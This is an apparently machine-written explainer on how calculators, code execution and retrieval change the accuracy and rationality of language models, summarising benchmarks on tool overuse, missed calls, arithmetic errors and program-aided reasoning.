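# Calculators, code and retrieval as external aids to rationality in language models

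## What a tool call is, and what it could make more rational

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain long division or probability theory and still get a particular sum wrong. The facts in their training data also stop at a certain date. Developers have therefore connected the models to outside software such as calculators, program interpreters and search engines. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, the software runs it, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before it answers.

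Tool use predates the current chatbots. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trace it to systems that fetched documents for a model to read, a dialogue model with a calculator attached (LaMDA), and a model that browsed the web for evidence (WebGPT). Ordinary chat interfaces can now search the web and run programs, as Liu (2026) notes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Whether these tools make a model more rational depends on what rationality requires and which part of the work the tool takes over.

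### How a call interrupts the text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable", for example, might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which "a" is followed by "b", then "a b" by "c", then "a b c" by "d". This loop produces every answer, whatever its length. The sequence so far is called the model's context, and the probabilities depend only on that context and the parameters fixed in training.

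Without a tool, a language model generates the answer to an arithmetic problem the same way it generates any other text. After "400 divided by 1400 is", it produces digits that training has made probable. These are often right, but nothing in the procedure checks them.

During a tool call, the software appends a tool's output to the text instead of the model's next token. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. Partway through a sentence about 1,400 participants, 400 of whom passed a test, the model writes "Calculator(400 / 1400)" followed by an arrow. At the arrow, the software pauses generation, runs the calculator, inserts 0.29 and lets the model continue, and the finished sentence gives the share as 29%. The model wrote the division problem and used the answer added to its context, but the calculator did the division.

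Newer systems do the same with more packaging. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone can download, prints the raw text of a call. Asked about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a short note that it needs the weather function, then the function's name and the location, then a special token that marks the call. The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses. The running falls to the scaffold: the software around a model that runs its tool calls, stores results and decides when the model is called again. (Many engineers call it a harness.)

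The model also has little information about the tool. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) defines a tool by its name, documentation, parameters and executable program, and a call by the name plus the values that the model fills in. Only the descriptions enter the model's context, so the model cannot check a calculator by inspecting its program.

How does a model come to write such requests at all? Sometimes a developer simply describes the tool in the prompt and adds a few examples. The alternative is training. Schick and colleagues had a model insert candidate calls into ordinary web text, ran them, and kept only those that made the following text easier to predict. In their notation, a call survived if

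$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

where $L^+$ is the model's prediction error on the following tokens when it has both the call and its result, $L^-$ is the error without the result (with or without the call, whichever is smaller), and $\tau$ is a threshold. This rewards a call for helping to predict what a human wrote next. That usually goes together with being right, but it is a different target.

### One call from question to answer

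Suppose a bank's filter flags suspicious card payments. One payment in 100 is fraudulent. The filter flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 5% of the legitimate ones. A clerk asks a model how likely a flagged payment is to be fraudulent.

The model can use a program interpreter or a search engine, and it chooses the interpreter. It then writes the tool's input, a one-line program that divides 0.01 × 0.90 by the sum of 0.01 × 0.90 and 0.99 × 0.05. The scaffold runs the program and returns the output, 0.1538. The model reads this and gives a final answer of about 15%. OpenAI's *function calling* guide lists five steps from the developer's side, because the application has to contact the model twice, first with the question and the list of tools and then with the tool's output. If the model responds the second time with another call instead of an answer, the cycle repeats.

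### What the three tools return

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. This definition covers everything from calendars to music players. The tools that matter most for reasoning are calculators, code and retrieval, and their results deserve trust for different reasons.

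A calculator takes a formula and returns a number that is exact up to the calculator's precision. Toolformer's calculator handled only the four basic operations and rounded to two decimal places, so it returned 0.29 for 400/1400, which is about 0.2857.

Code execution means running a program that the model has written and returning its printed output. It can do far more than a calculator, including simulations and long chains of steps. The interpreter follows the program exactly, so any mistake the model made in writing it carries through to the output.

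Retrieval means searching for documents that someone else wrote and giving them to the model to read before it answers. Wang and colleagues point out that a search engine both computes which documents resemble the query and brings in information from the outside world. The computation can be correct and still return a page that is out of date or false. The model also has to find the relevant sentence by reading rather than by calculation.

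### Three norms of rationality

*Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2024) lists four conditions that a rational system must meet, without claiming they are sufficient: its decisions rest on facts, it does not contradict itself, irrelevant context does not sway it, and it can rank its options by their expected outcomes. Three narrower norms are more convenient for measuring the effects of tools, since each has a right answer to compare against.

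In a valid calculation, the result follows from the inputs by the rules of arithmetic or logic. For example, 90 divided by 585 is 0.1538, whatever the numbers stand for.

Coherent probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule, are the norm for belief under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies two elements. The laws of probability constrain which degrees of belief can rationally stand together (someone 70% sure of rain must be 30% sure of no rain), and a further rule governs how beliefs change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' rule is

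$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$, the posterior, is its probability after taking the evidence into account. The equation is a theorem, and nobody disputes it. The norm also requires someone who learns $E$ to move their belief in $H$ to $P(H \mid E)$. For example, a flag should move the clerk's belief in fraud from 1% to about 15%.

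The third norm is to choose the action with the highest expected value, meaning the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$EV(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid E)\, V(a, s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the possible states of the world and $V(a,s)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$. For example, suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $20. Letting a flagged payment through then loses about $31 on average and blocking it loses about $17, so the bank should block it.

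The norms build on each other. A slip in the arithmetic corrupts the posterior, and a wrong posterior can tip the decision.

### What moves outside the model and what stays

Hu and colleagues describe program-aided models, which write code for the numerical part of a problem, as a way to "externalize computation". The term also fits calculators and retrieval. A step is externalized when the norm requires it and a tool performs it. In the fraud case, the norm requires a multiplication, a sum and a division, and the interpreter does them.

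There is a decent argument that tool calls should make models more rational. Jiang and colleagues draw on bounded rationality, the view that agents depart from the best decision mainly because they have too little computing capacity and working memory. Tools supply both. They also give the same output for the same input, and irrelevant story details around the numbers don't affect them. The measured gains can be large. The larger of OpenAI's two models, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, tools raised its accuracy from 50.4% to 72.9% at the lowest reasoning setting, but only from 92.5% to 97.9% at the highest. The smaller gain is partly a ceiling effect, but long written reasoning also seems to provide much of the benefit that tools would otherwise provide.

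The argument has a gap, though, because the model picks which numbers to send to the tool, and the irrelevant story may influence that choice. More generally, the model still determines whether to call a tool, what to ask it, and whether to use the result in its answer. Each of these choices can violate the same norms that the tool was supposed to help the model meet.

By the third norm, a call is worth making when the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the delay and the chance of a misleading result. A model violates this norm if it multiplies two nine-digit numbers without using an available calculator and its unaided error rate is high. It also violates the norm if it runs a web search for the capital of France. Anthropic advises against using tools for general-knowledge questions because every call adds at least one round trip. Developers can also influence the decision to call. OpenAI's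 interface lets them force or forbid a call, and Schick and colleagues let their model start a call whenever the opening token was among the ten most probable, rather than only when it was the most probable, as is usual. Some of what looks like a model's judgment about when it needs help can therefore come from settings in the software around it.

Choosing what to ask a tool is harder than it looks. Suppose the model's program divides 0.90 by the sum of 0.90 and 0.05. The interpreter correctly returns 0.947, and the model tells the clerk that a flagged payment is almost certainly fraudulent. But the program does not account for how rare fraud is. This is a formulation error, in which a program correctly computes the wrong quantity. More computing power would not fix it, and the bounded-rationality argument does not apply, because the right calculation is not meaningfully longer or harder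 for a computer.

The second norm governs whether to believe the result. A tool's output is evidence, and how much it should change the model's answer depends on how reliable the tool is and how plausible the number was beforehand. If the interpreter returns a probability of 1.54, the model should discard it, but discarding 0.15 because it seems low would be trusting the tool too little. Models also tend to trust tools too much. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) found that models given answers from a deliberately broken calculator often copied them. OpenAI's two models rank tool outputs below every other source when instructions conflict, but this ranking doesn't establish whether a number is true.

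### Where a wrong result comes from

Sun and colleagues separate three sources of a wrong tool result: a wrong input, missing context and a faulty tool. They write $i$ for the tool's input, $c$ for the context, $t$ for the tool and $o$ for its output, put a star on the ideal version of each, and let $d$ measure the distance between actual and ideal. The output is good enough if all three components are:

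$$d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t,t^*)<\epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o,o^*)<\epsilon$$

In their prose, they make the stronger claim that the output is accurate *only* if all three hold. The formula is safer, because two errors can occasionally cancel.

The main problem for calculators and interpreters is wrong inputs, since they otherwise do as instructed. Some wrong inputs trigger an error message. Sun and colleagues give the case of a model that types "15 x 58" with the letter x where the calculator expects an asterisk. OpenAI's weather example contains another detectable error. The developer's text defines a function called "get_current_weather", but the printed call uses "get_weather", which a strict scaffold would reject. The program that ignores how rare fraud is would run in any interpreter and return a wrong answer. This is a silent error, a wrong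 or unusable tool result that arrives without any error message.

Missing context is a different problem, because the input may be correct given the information the model has. Suppose the clerk's question concerns foreign payments, where one in 20 is fraudulent, but nobody has mentioned this. The program will then use 0.01 where it should use 0.05, and the correct posterior is about 49%. Sun and colleagues give the example of a household robot that cannot plan around an object in a closed cupboard until it has opened the door.

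A tool can also be at fault when the input and context are both fine. A search engine may have a poor index, and an image recogniser may label a tomato as an apple. Such failures mostly produce no error message, so the model has to rely on indirect signs, such as a conflicting result from a second tool or a result that changes when the call is repeated. Rewriting the input helps with a typing mistake, but if the tool is faulty, it is better to switch to another one.

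Not every wrong result needs fixing. Sun and colleagues count an error as critical only if it makes the final task go worse. If the fraud problem is worked one step at a time on a calculator that rounds like Toolformer's, 0.009 becomes 0.01, 0.0495 becomes 0.05, and the final answer is 0.17 instead of 0.15. That silent error of nearly two percentage points matters to the clerk who wanted the probability, but it doesn't change the bank's decision to block the payment, because with those costs blocking is better at any probability above about 9%.

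## Deciding whether a question needs a tool

Under the expected-value norm, a model should call a tool when

$$v\,G > c$$

Here $v$ is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, $c$ covers fees, extra tokens and delay, and $G$ is the probability of a right answer with the call minus the probability without it. Questions that the model gets right either way, or wrong either way, add equally to both probabilities and cancel out. That leaves

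$$G = P(\text{model wrong, tool route right}) - P(\text{model right, tool route wrong})$$

The "tool route" is the whole path from the request through the result to the final answer, so it can fail even when the tool works perfectly.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly by itself. Calling a tool for every question corrects 70 of the 200 wrong answers but makes 30 of the 800 right ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. For the bank clerk, blocking a flagged payment is about $14 better on average than letting it through, so 4 extra points of accuracy on that choice are worth about 55 cents, far more than it costs to run a one-line program.

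Now take easier questions, where the model's base accuracy (its accuracy without tools) is 98%. Only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, so even a perfect tool can't rescue more than 20. If the tool rescues and spoils at the same rates as before (35% of wrong answers and 3.75% of right ones), it rescues 7 and spoils about 37, and accuracy drops by 3 points. In general, with base accuracy $b$, rescue rate $r$ and spoiling rate $s$,

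$$G = (1-b)\,r - b\,s$$

which is positive only when $b < r/(r+s)$. With these rates the sign turns at a base accuracy of about 90%. Above that, the model should decline the call even if it is free.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways that search can spoil a correct answer. The retrieved text may contradict something the model had correctly memorised, or the search may return nothing and the model may replace its correct answer with "insufficient information".

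### Measured rescues and losses

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured both terms directly. They asked seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, once without web search, once with a compulsory search, and once with the choice left to the model. They then worked out the best policy in hindsight, which searches only where the search turned out to help. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure factual accuracy. Five of the models show the range:

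| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

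For gpt-oss-120b, search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that had been poor or middling and worsened 32% of the 150 that had been good. The hindsight column is an upper limit that no model could reach in practice, since it depends on seeing both outcomes first. Part of the hindsight score is probably luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary at random from run to run, and picking the better of two runs would raise its score even if searching did nothing.

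When searching was optional, GPT-5.5 made about 160 searches, which cost $0.94 in total, or roughly 0.6 cents each. Compulsory search raised its score by only 0.01, so, ignoring the cost of extra tokens, searching every time would pay only if a fully accurate description were worth more than about 60 cents. Mistral gains 0.13 from compulsory search, so its threshold at the same price is under 5 cents.

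In mathematics, too, whether tools help or hurt accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) first ran a range of models without tools, eight times on each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They classed a problem as simple for a model if at least half of its runs were right, and then offered the model tools. With tools, the average accuracy of six frontier models fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the rest. Gemini 3 lost 11 points on the simple problems and gained 51 on the others.

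Some of this is regression to the mean, because the same runs were used to sort the problems and to set the baseline. A problem that a model got right partly by luck would tend to score lower on a second attempt, with or without tools. Luck is very unlikely to explain a 51-point gain, but it makes the losses of a few points harder to interpret.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to find where such losses arise. They tested models under four conditions on GSM8K problems, most of them with distracting text added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% with ordinary written reasoning and 86.8% when it had to use the tool-call format but had no tool. It scored 48.8% with a dummy tool that returned nothing useful and 76.6% with a working calculator. The calculator raised the score by about 28 points over the dummy tool but left it about 14 points below ordinary written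 reasoning. The researchers call the loss caused by the calling procedure the "tool-use tax".

Most of those 28 points came from questions that didn't need the calculator. GPT-4.1-mini got 780 questions right with the calculator and wrong with the dummy, but it had already solved 744 of them (95%) by written reasoning. For two Qwen models, the overlap was 90% and 94%.

The dummy tool is a strange baseline, though, because a model that calls the calculator and gets nothing back may well do worse than one that never called it. That would inflate both the tax and the apparent gain. The net loss is more reliable, and the distracting text doesn't explain it, because the gap was larger on the original problems, at 18 points. Even when the calculator returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the net loss was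 at most 2.5 points. GSM8K is an unfavourable case for tools because these models already solve 85–91% of it alone, so the result shouldn't be generalised to problems they mostly get wrong.

### Calls that nobody needed

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, gave needless calling a measure. If a model can answer a share $\alpha$ of all questions without tools, and calls a tool anyway on a share $\beta$ of those, its tool overuse rate is

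$$O = \alpha\,\beta$$

If a model can answer 80% of the questions unaided but still calls a tool on half of those, its overuse rate is 40%. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate above 50% on GSM8K. Qian and colleagues also gave 50 problems that needed no tools to two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls, 35 of them to a file system, in some cases to save results it already had. The agents took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT model alone. These are old systems, but Zeng and colleagues found that newer models also call tools only slightly more often on harder problems. The six frontier models they tested averaged 0.53 calls on a simple problem and 0.58 on a complex one.

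Training is one likely cause. Developers often train tool use by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer is correct. Such a reward sets $c$ to zero, so it never discourages a call that changes nothing. Zeng and colleagues found that the number of calls rose by 65% during this kind of training. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 61% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy.

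This can't be the whole explanation, because a reward for correctness should still discourage tool calls that turn right answers into wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues propose that models also misjudge what they can do unaided. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it solved without tools in over 90% of 1,024 attempts.

Qian and colleagues trained models to judge when a tool is needed. They built questions that mix steps a model handles well with steps it doesn't, and gave each step a written reason for using or not using a tool. The trained models made 24% fewer tool calls, and their performance improved by over 37%.

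An unneeded tool can make a model's answers less accurate even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2% right without tools, but only 63.5% with a related but useless tool available, such as an astronomical data lookup for the planet question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could name an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available it said it could only provide weather information.

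The model seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it could answer. The effect is large but specific to particular models, since Grok 4.1 Fast wasn't affected. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict what the model may answer brought Llama 3.3 70B back up from 38.0% to 83.6%. But the same instruction reduced gpt-oss-20b's tool use on questions that needed the tool, from 94.4% to 72.4%.

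### Calls that never happened

Missed tool calls are harder to notice than unnecessary ones, because a confident answer from memory looks the same whether or not the model should have checked it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this error with 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In these tasks, the tool returns a value that differs from what a model would be likely to remember or guess, so the answer would usually reveal a skipped call. Another 250 tasks need no tool.

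All 19 models in the main comparison skipped necessary calls, from 12% of them for Grok 4.3 to 29% for Qwen2.5 7B. These figures include calls too malformed to run. Seventeen of the models made needless calls on at most 1.6% of the tasks that required no tool. This pattern looks like the opposite of the overuse findings, but Soni's prompt told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, which probably explains some of the low rate of needless calls.

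The two exceptions were Llama 3.1 models. The 70-billion-parameter version called a tool on 78% of the tasks that didn't need one and skipped 24% of the calls it did need. A model can therefore overuse and underuse tools at the same time, and a general push towards more or fewer calls won't fix both problems.

Mistral is the clearest case of underuse in the table above. It never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Zeng and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on the problems they almost always got wrong unaided, where a tool had the most room to improve results. They suggest that the models treated wrong solutions as finished.

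### Information about need that goes unused

Does a model call badly because it lacks information about its own limits, or because that information doesn't reach its behaviour? Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to separate these possibilities. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools, and 2,700 test tasks. The environments fall into three groups according to the question a model would have to answer about itself:

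- "Can I compute this?" The tasks run from 20 + 20 to multiplying numbers in the billions and trillions. (The model knows the operation, but its unaided arithmetic breaks down as the numbers grow.)
- "Do I know this?" The tasks run from the capital of France to facts about invented entities, which no model can have memorised.
- "Can I execute this reliably?" The tasks run from predicting the output of a one-line program to tracing code through dozens of steps.

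Fifteen environments contain single problems, and the other three chain three problems together so that each answer feeds into the next. Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, six Qwen and Llama models averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium and 15% on hard, which is consistent with the difficulty labels.

Given tools and no advice about using them, the models called them freely. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy single problems. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced the calls, including necessary ones. Qwen3-14B went from 2,211 calls to 1,020 over all 2,250 single problems, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped a little on easy tasks, but it led the Llama models to describe the calls they intended to make without ever producing a valid one. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy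 fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues then examined the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes while reading a question and uses to produce its first output token. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model had failed it without one, and trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) to predict that label from the hidden states alone. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model.

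The probe also did well within each difficulty level, scoring between 83% and 96%, so it detects something finer than the benchmark's three difficulty labels. But "already know" in the paper's title is strong wording, because the experiment shows only that a classifier can extract the information. The model may not use it when it writes.

The information is still useful in practice. A method called Probe&Prefill uses the probe to choose a sentence, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and starts the model's reply with it. Averaged over the six models, this removed 38% of tool calls on the single problems and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On the chained problems, it corrected underuse. Llama 3.3 70B increased its calls from 985 to 1,789 on 450 three-step tasks, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 80%.

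Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, found a similar gap without looking inside the models. They first asked each model which tools a task required, then let it work freely. On 398 tasks, such as translation and summarising, that they had classed as needing no tool, GPT-5 correctly said it needed none 94% of the time but avoided using one only 59% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 68% and 33%. DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem on tasks that did require tools. The tools it said it needed scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the required set, but the tools it actually called scored only 55.9. GPT-4o, by contrast, acted better than it judged, claiming to need tools on tasks where it then did without them.

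### Why not call every time?

There is a reasonable case for always calling the tool. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, compulsory search scored at least as well as the model's own choice for all seven models. If models choose this badly, removing the choice does little harm, at least on questions about obscure entities, where there are many wrong answers to rescue. The case is stronger still for a calculator on pure multiplication. The calculator is exact and uses negligible compute, and Wu and colleagues found that its successful use removed most errors and spoiled very few correct answers. When both $c$ and the spoiling rate are close to zero, following the rule means calling nearly every time.

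Calling a tool for every question fails as a general policy, partly because each call takes time. A delay of a few seconds is trivial for a medical question but annoying when the user asks for the capital of France, and it adds up when an agent makes dozens of calls in one task.

Tools also differ in reliability. *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (Zhang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) assigns each tool a cost based on how consistently it works across inputs, how easy it is to debug, and how complicated its inputs are. The model proposes up to four plans, adds up their costs and carries out the lowest-cost plan that it predicts will be accurate. In one question, the model has to estimate patent acceptance rates in early 2013 from the monthly rates for 2009 to 2012. A plan that loads the data and averages past rates with a short program has a cost of 6, 3 for each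 step. A plan that adds a statistical forecasting model has a cost of 13.2. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to choose plans this way reduced its average cost on questions of medium difficulty from 25.1 to 13.5, and accuracy improved on most questions across the models tested.

It makes sense to count difficulty of inspection as a cost, because someone may have to find the mistake later. Reliability fits less well as a cost. An unreliable tool corrects fewer wrong answers and spoils more right ones, which already lowers $G$, so including reliability in $c$ would penalise the tool twice. The costs are also set by hand, with no rule for weighing them against the value of a right answer. If acceptance rates were climbing steadily, the low-cost average would give the wrong answer despite being easy to inspect.

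The last objection to calling a tool every time is that the model may pose the request badly. Suppose it writes the wrong calculation one time in ten and then trusts the result. Even with a perfect calculator, it will be right at most 90% of the time, so a model that is right 95% of the time unaided should answer without it. A bad request does less harm when the same misunderstanding would have ruined the unaided answer too. For example, a model that ignores how rare fraud is will get the clerk's question wrong with or without a code interpreter.

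Poor decisions about when to call a tool can greatly lower a model's accuracy. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with very large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of problems and got 2% right. When Wu and colleagues capped its calls at 20% of problems, it got 14% right. They also trained a probe like the one for When2Tool to send problems to a tool whenever the model was likely to fail alone. It raised Mistral's search score from 0.70 to 0.79, but lowered its accuracy on GSM-Hard from 51% to 43%. The probe predicts only whether the model would fail alone, and Mistral often failed with the calculator too. Wu and colleagues had much less success predicting whether a call would help, because that depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

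## Handing arithmetic to a calculator or a program

A language model has the most reason to call a tool for pure arithmetic, because the methods of adding and multiplying it learns from its training text are only approximate.

### Why models slip

Arithmetic is hard for language models partly because a single token can hold several digits. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 4738 becomes "473" and "8", while 47382 becomes "473" and "82". The token "473" stands for 4,730 in the first number and 47,300 in the second, and the model has to work out which from the tokens that follow.

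Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked six models to add pairs of random numbers between 1 and 100 digits long, with 100 pairs at each length. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most wrong answers fitted one of two patterns. In a misalignment, the answer begins as the sum would if one number were shifted sideways. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds to 10. The two patterns covered 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

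Misalignment seems to be related to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no short token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o typically shifted a number by three digits, which is one whole token. But models that give each digit its own token made more misalignment errors overall.

Close carries have more to do with how models represent quantities internally, a topic Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) review in *Close enough?*. Models appear to encode a number as a mixture of waves, where slow waves track its approximate size and fast ones track remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add two numbers by combining their helices. Other researchers found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and a carry requires the model to connect these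 digit-by-digit calculations.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) models the carry as a noisy estimate that gets rounded down. For any column, let

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down to a whole number. The model is assumed to round down $\Phi + \epsilon$ instead, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi$ lies a distance $\delta$ above a whole number, then

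$$P(\text{carry too small}) = Q(\delta/\sigma)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$.

For 57 + 48, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 15, so $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. Noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.05 has a 16% chance of pushing the estimate below 1, which loses the carry. For 57 + 88, $\Phi$ is 1.45, and the same noise would almost never cause an error.

Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. They fitted the noisy-carry formula to one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, and it did worse than a flat line. One likely reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99 the tens column carries 17, whereas a column in a sum of two numbers never carries more than 1.

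The wrong answers were still far from random. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by an average of only 1.1%, and an answer that close is hard to recognise as wrong by looking at it. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this odd-even pattern, so it may be specific to the Qwen family.

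### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting all $t$ steps right is then $p^t$. For 40 steps at 99.5% each,

$$0.995^{40} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one calculation in five goes wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

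$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has an even chance of completing about 138 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693, so cutting the error rate to a fifth makes calculations about five times as long feasible.

Models' errors on different carries are roughly independent. Bie and colleagues selected additions with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and recorded where the first carry error occurred. The positions were close to what independent coin flips would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than predicted on the last carry.

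A language model's own arithmetic is less reliable over longer procedures. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn for the model to add to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

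Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more wrong totals there were, the worse the models did at turn 100, so errors made further errors more likely. In such cases $p^t$ is too high if $p$ is measured at the first step. The Qwen3 reasoning models didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A model that notices and fixes its own mistakes can also do better than $p^t$.

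### One multiplication, in text and by program

To multiply 4,738 by 6,291 in text, a model can write out the usual partial products:

$$\begin{aligned}
4{,}738 \times 1 &= 4{,}738\\
4{,}738 \times 90 &= 426{,}420\\
4{,}738 \times 200 &= 947{,}600\\
4{,}738 \times 6{,}000 &= 28{,}428{,}000\\
\text{Sum} &= 29{,}806{,}758
\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the schoolbook method can take 32 steps: 16 single-digit products, 8 additions of a carry within the rows, and 8 column sums. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would get the whole calculation right about 85% of the time.

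The final sum is a likely place to fail. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that learned to write out this kind of working but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. In the examples inspected, it got the single-digit products and the zeros right, then failed on the last line, where it had to add as many as nine numbers at once. A model that small is weak evidence about large ones, but the sum above contains a close carry of the kind that large models get wrong. In the ten-thousands column, 2 + 4 + 2 plus a carried 2 makes exactly 10. If the 1 carried out of that column is dropped, the answer becomes 29,706,758, which is only 0.3% too low and ends in the right digit.

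If the model can run code, it writes "print(4738 * 6291)" and the interpreter returns 29806758. The work is then divided differently:

| Step | In text | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the question calls for this product | Model | Model |
| Copy the two numbers | Model | Model |
| 16 single-digit products | Model | Interpreter |
| 8 carries within rows | Model | Interpreter |
| 8 column sums | Model | Interpreter |
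| Copy the result into the answer | Model | Model |

The program does all 32 steps of arithmetic for the model. The remaining steps are easier, but models still occasionally get them wrong. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was far more accurate than the models without code execution. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run a program or when it miscopied the program's output. The program also doesn't prevent errors in formulating the problem.

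### Program-aided language models

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) ran an early and influential test of this division of labour in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models. They showed a model a few word problems, each solved by a short Python program. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by their price and subtracts the result from 23. The examples left out the final answers, so the model learned to write the program and leave the calculation to the interpreter.

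They compared this with two other ways of prompting the same model, OpenAI's Codex. About half the numbers in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the arithmetic is rarely hard. They therefore built GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 19.7% | 5.0% |
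| Written reasoning | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by an interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

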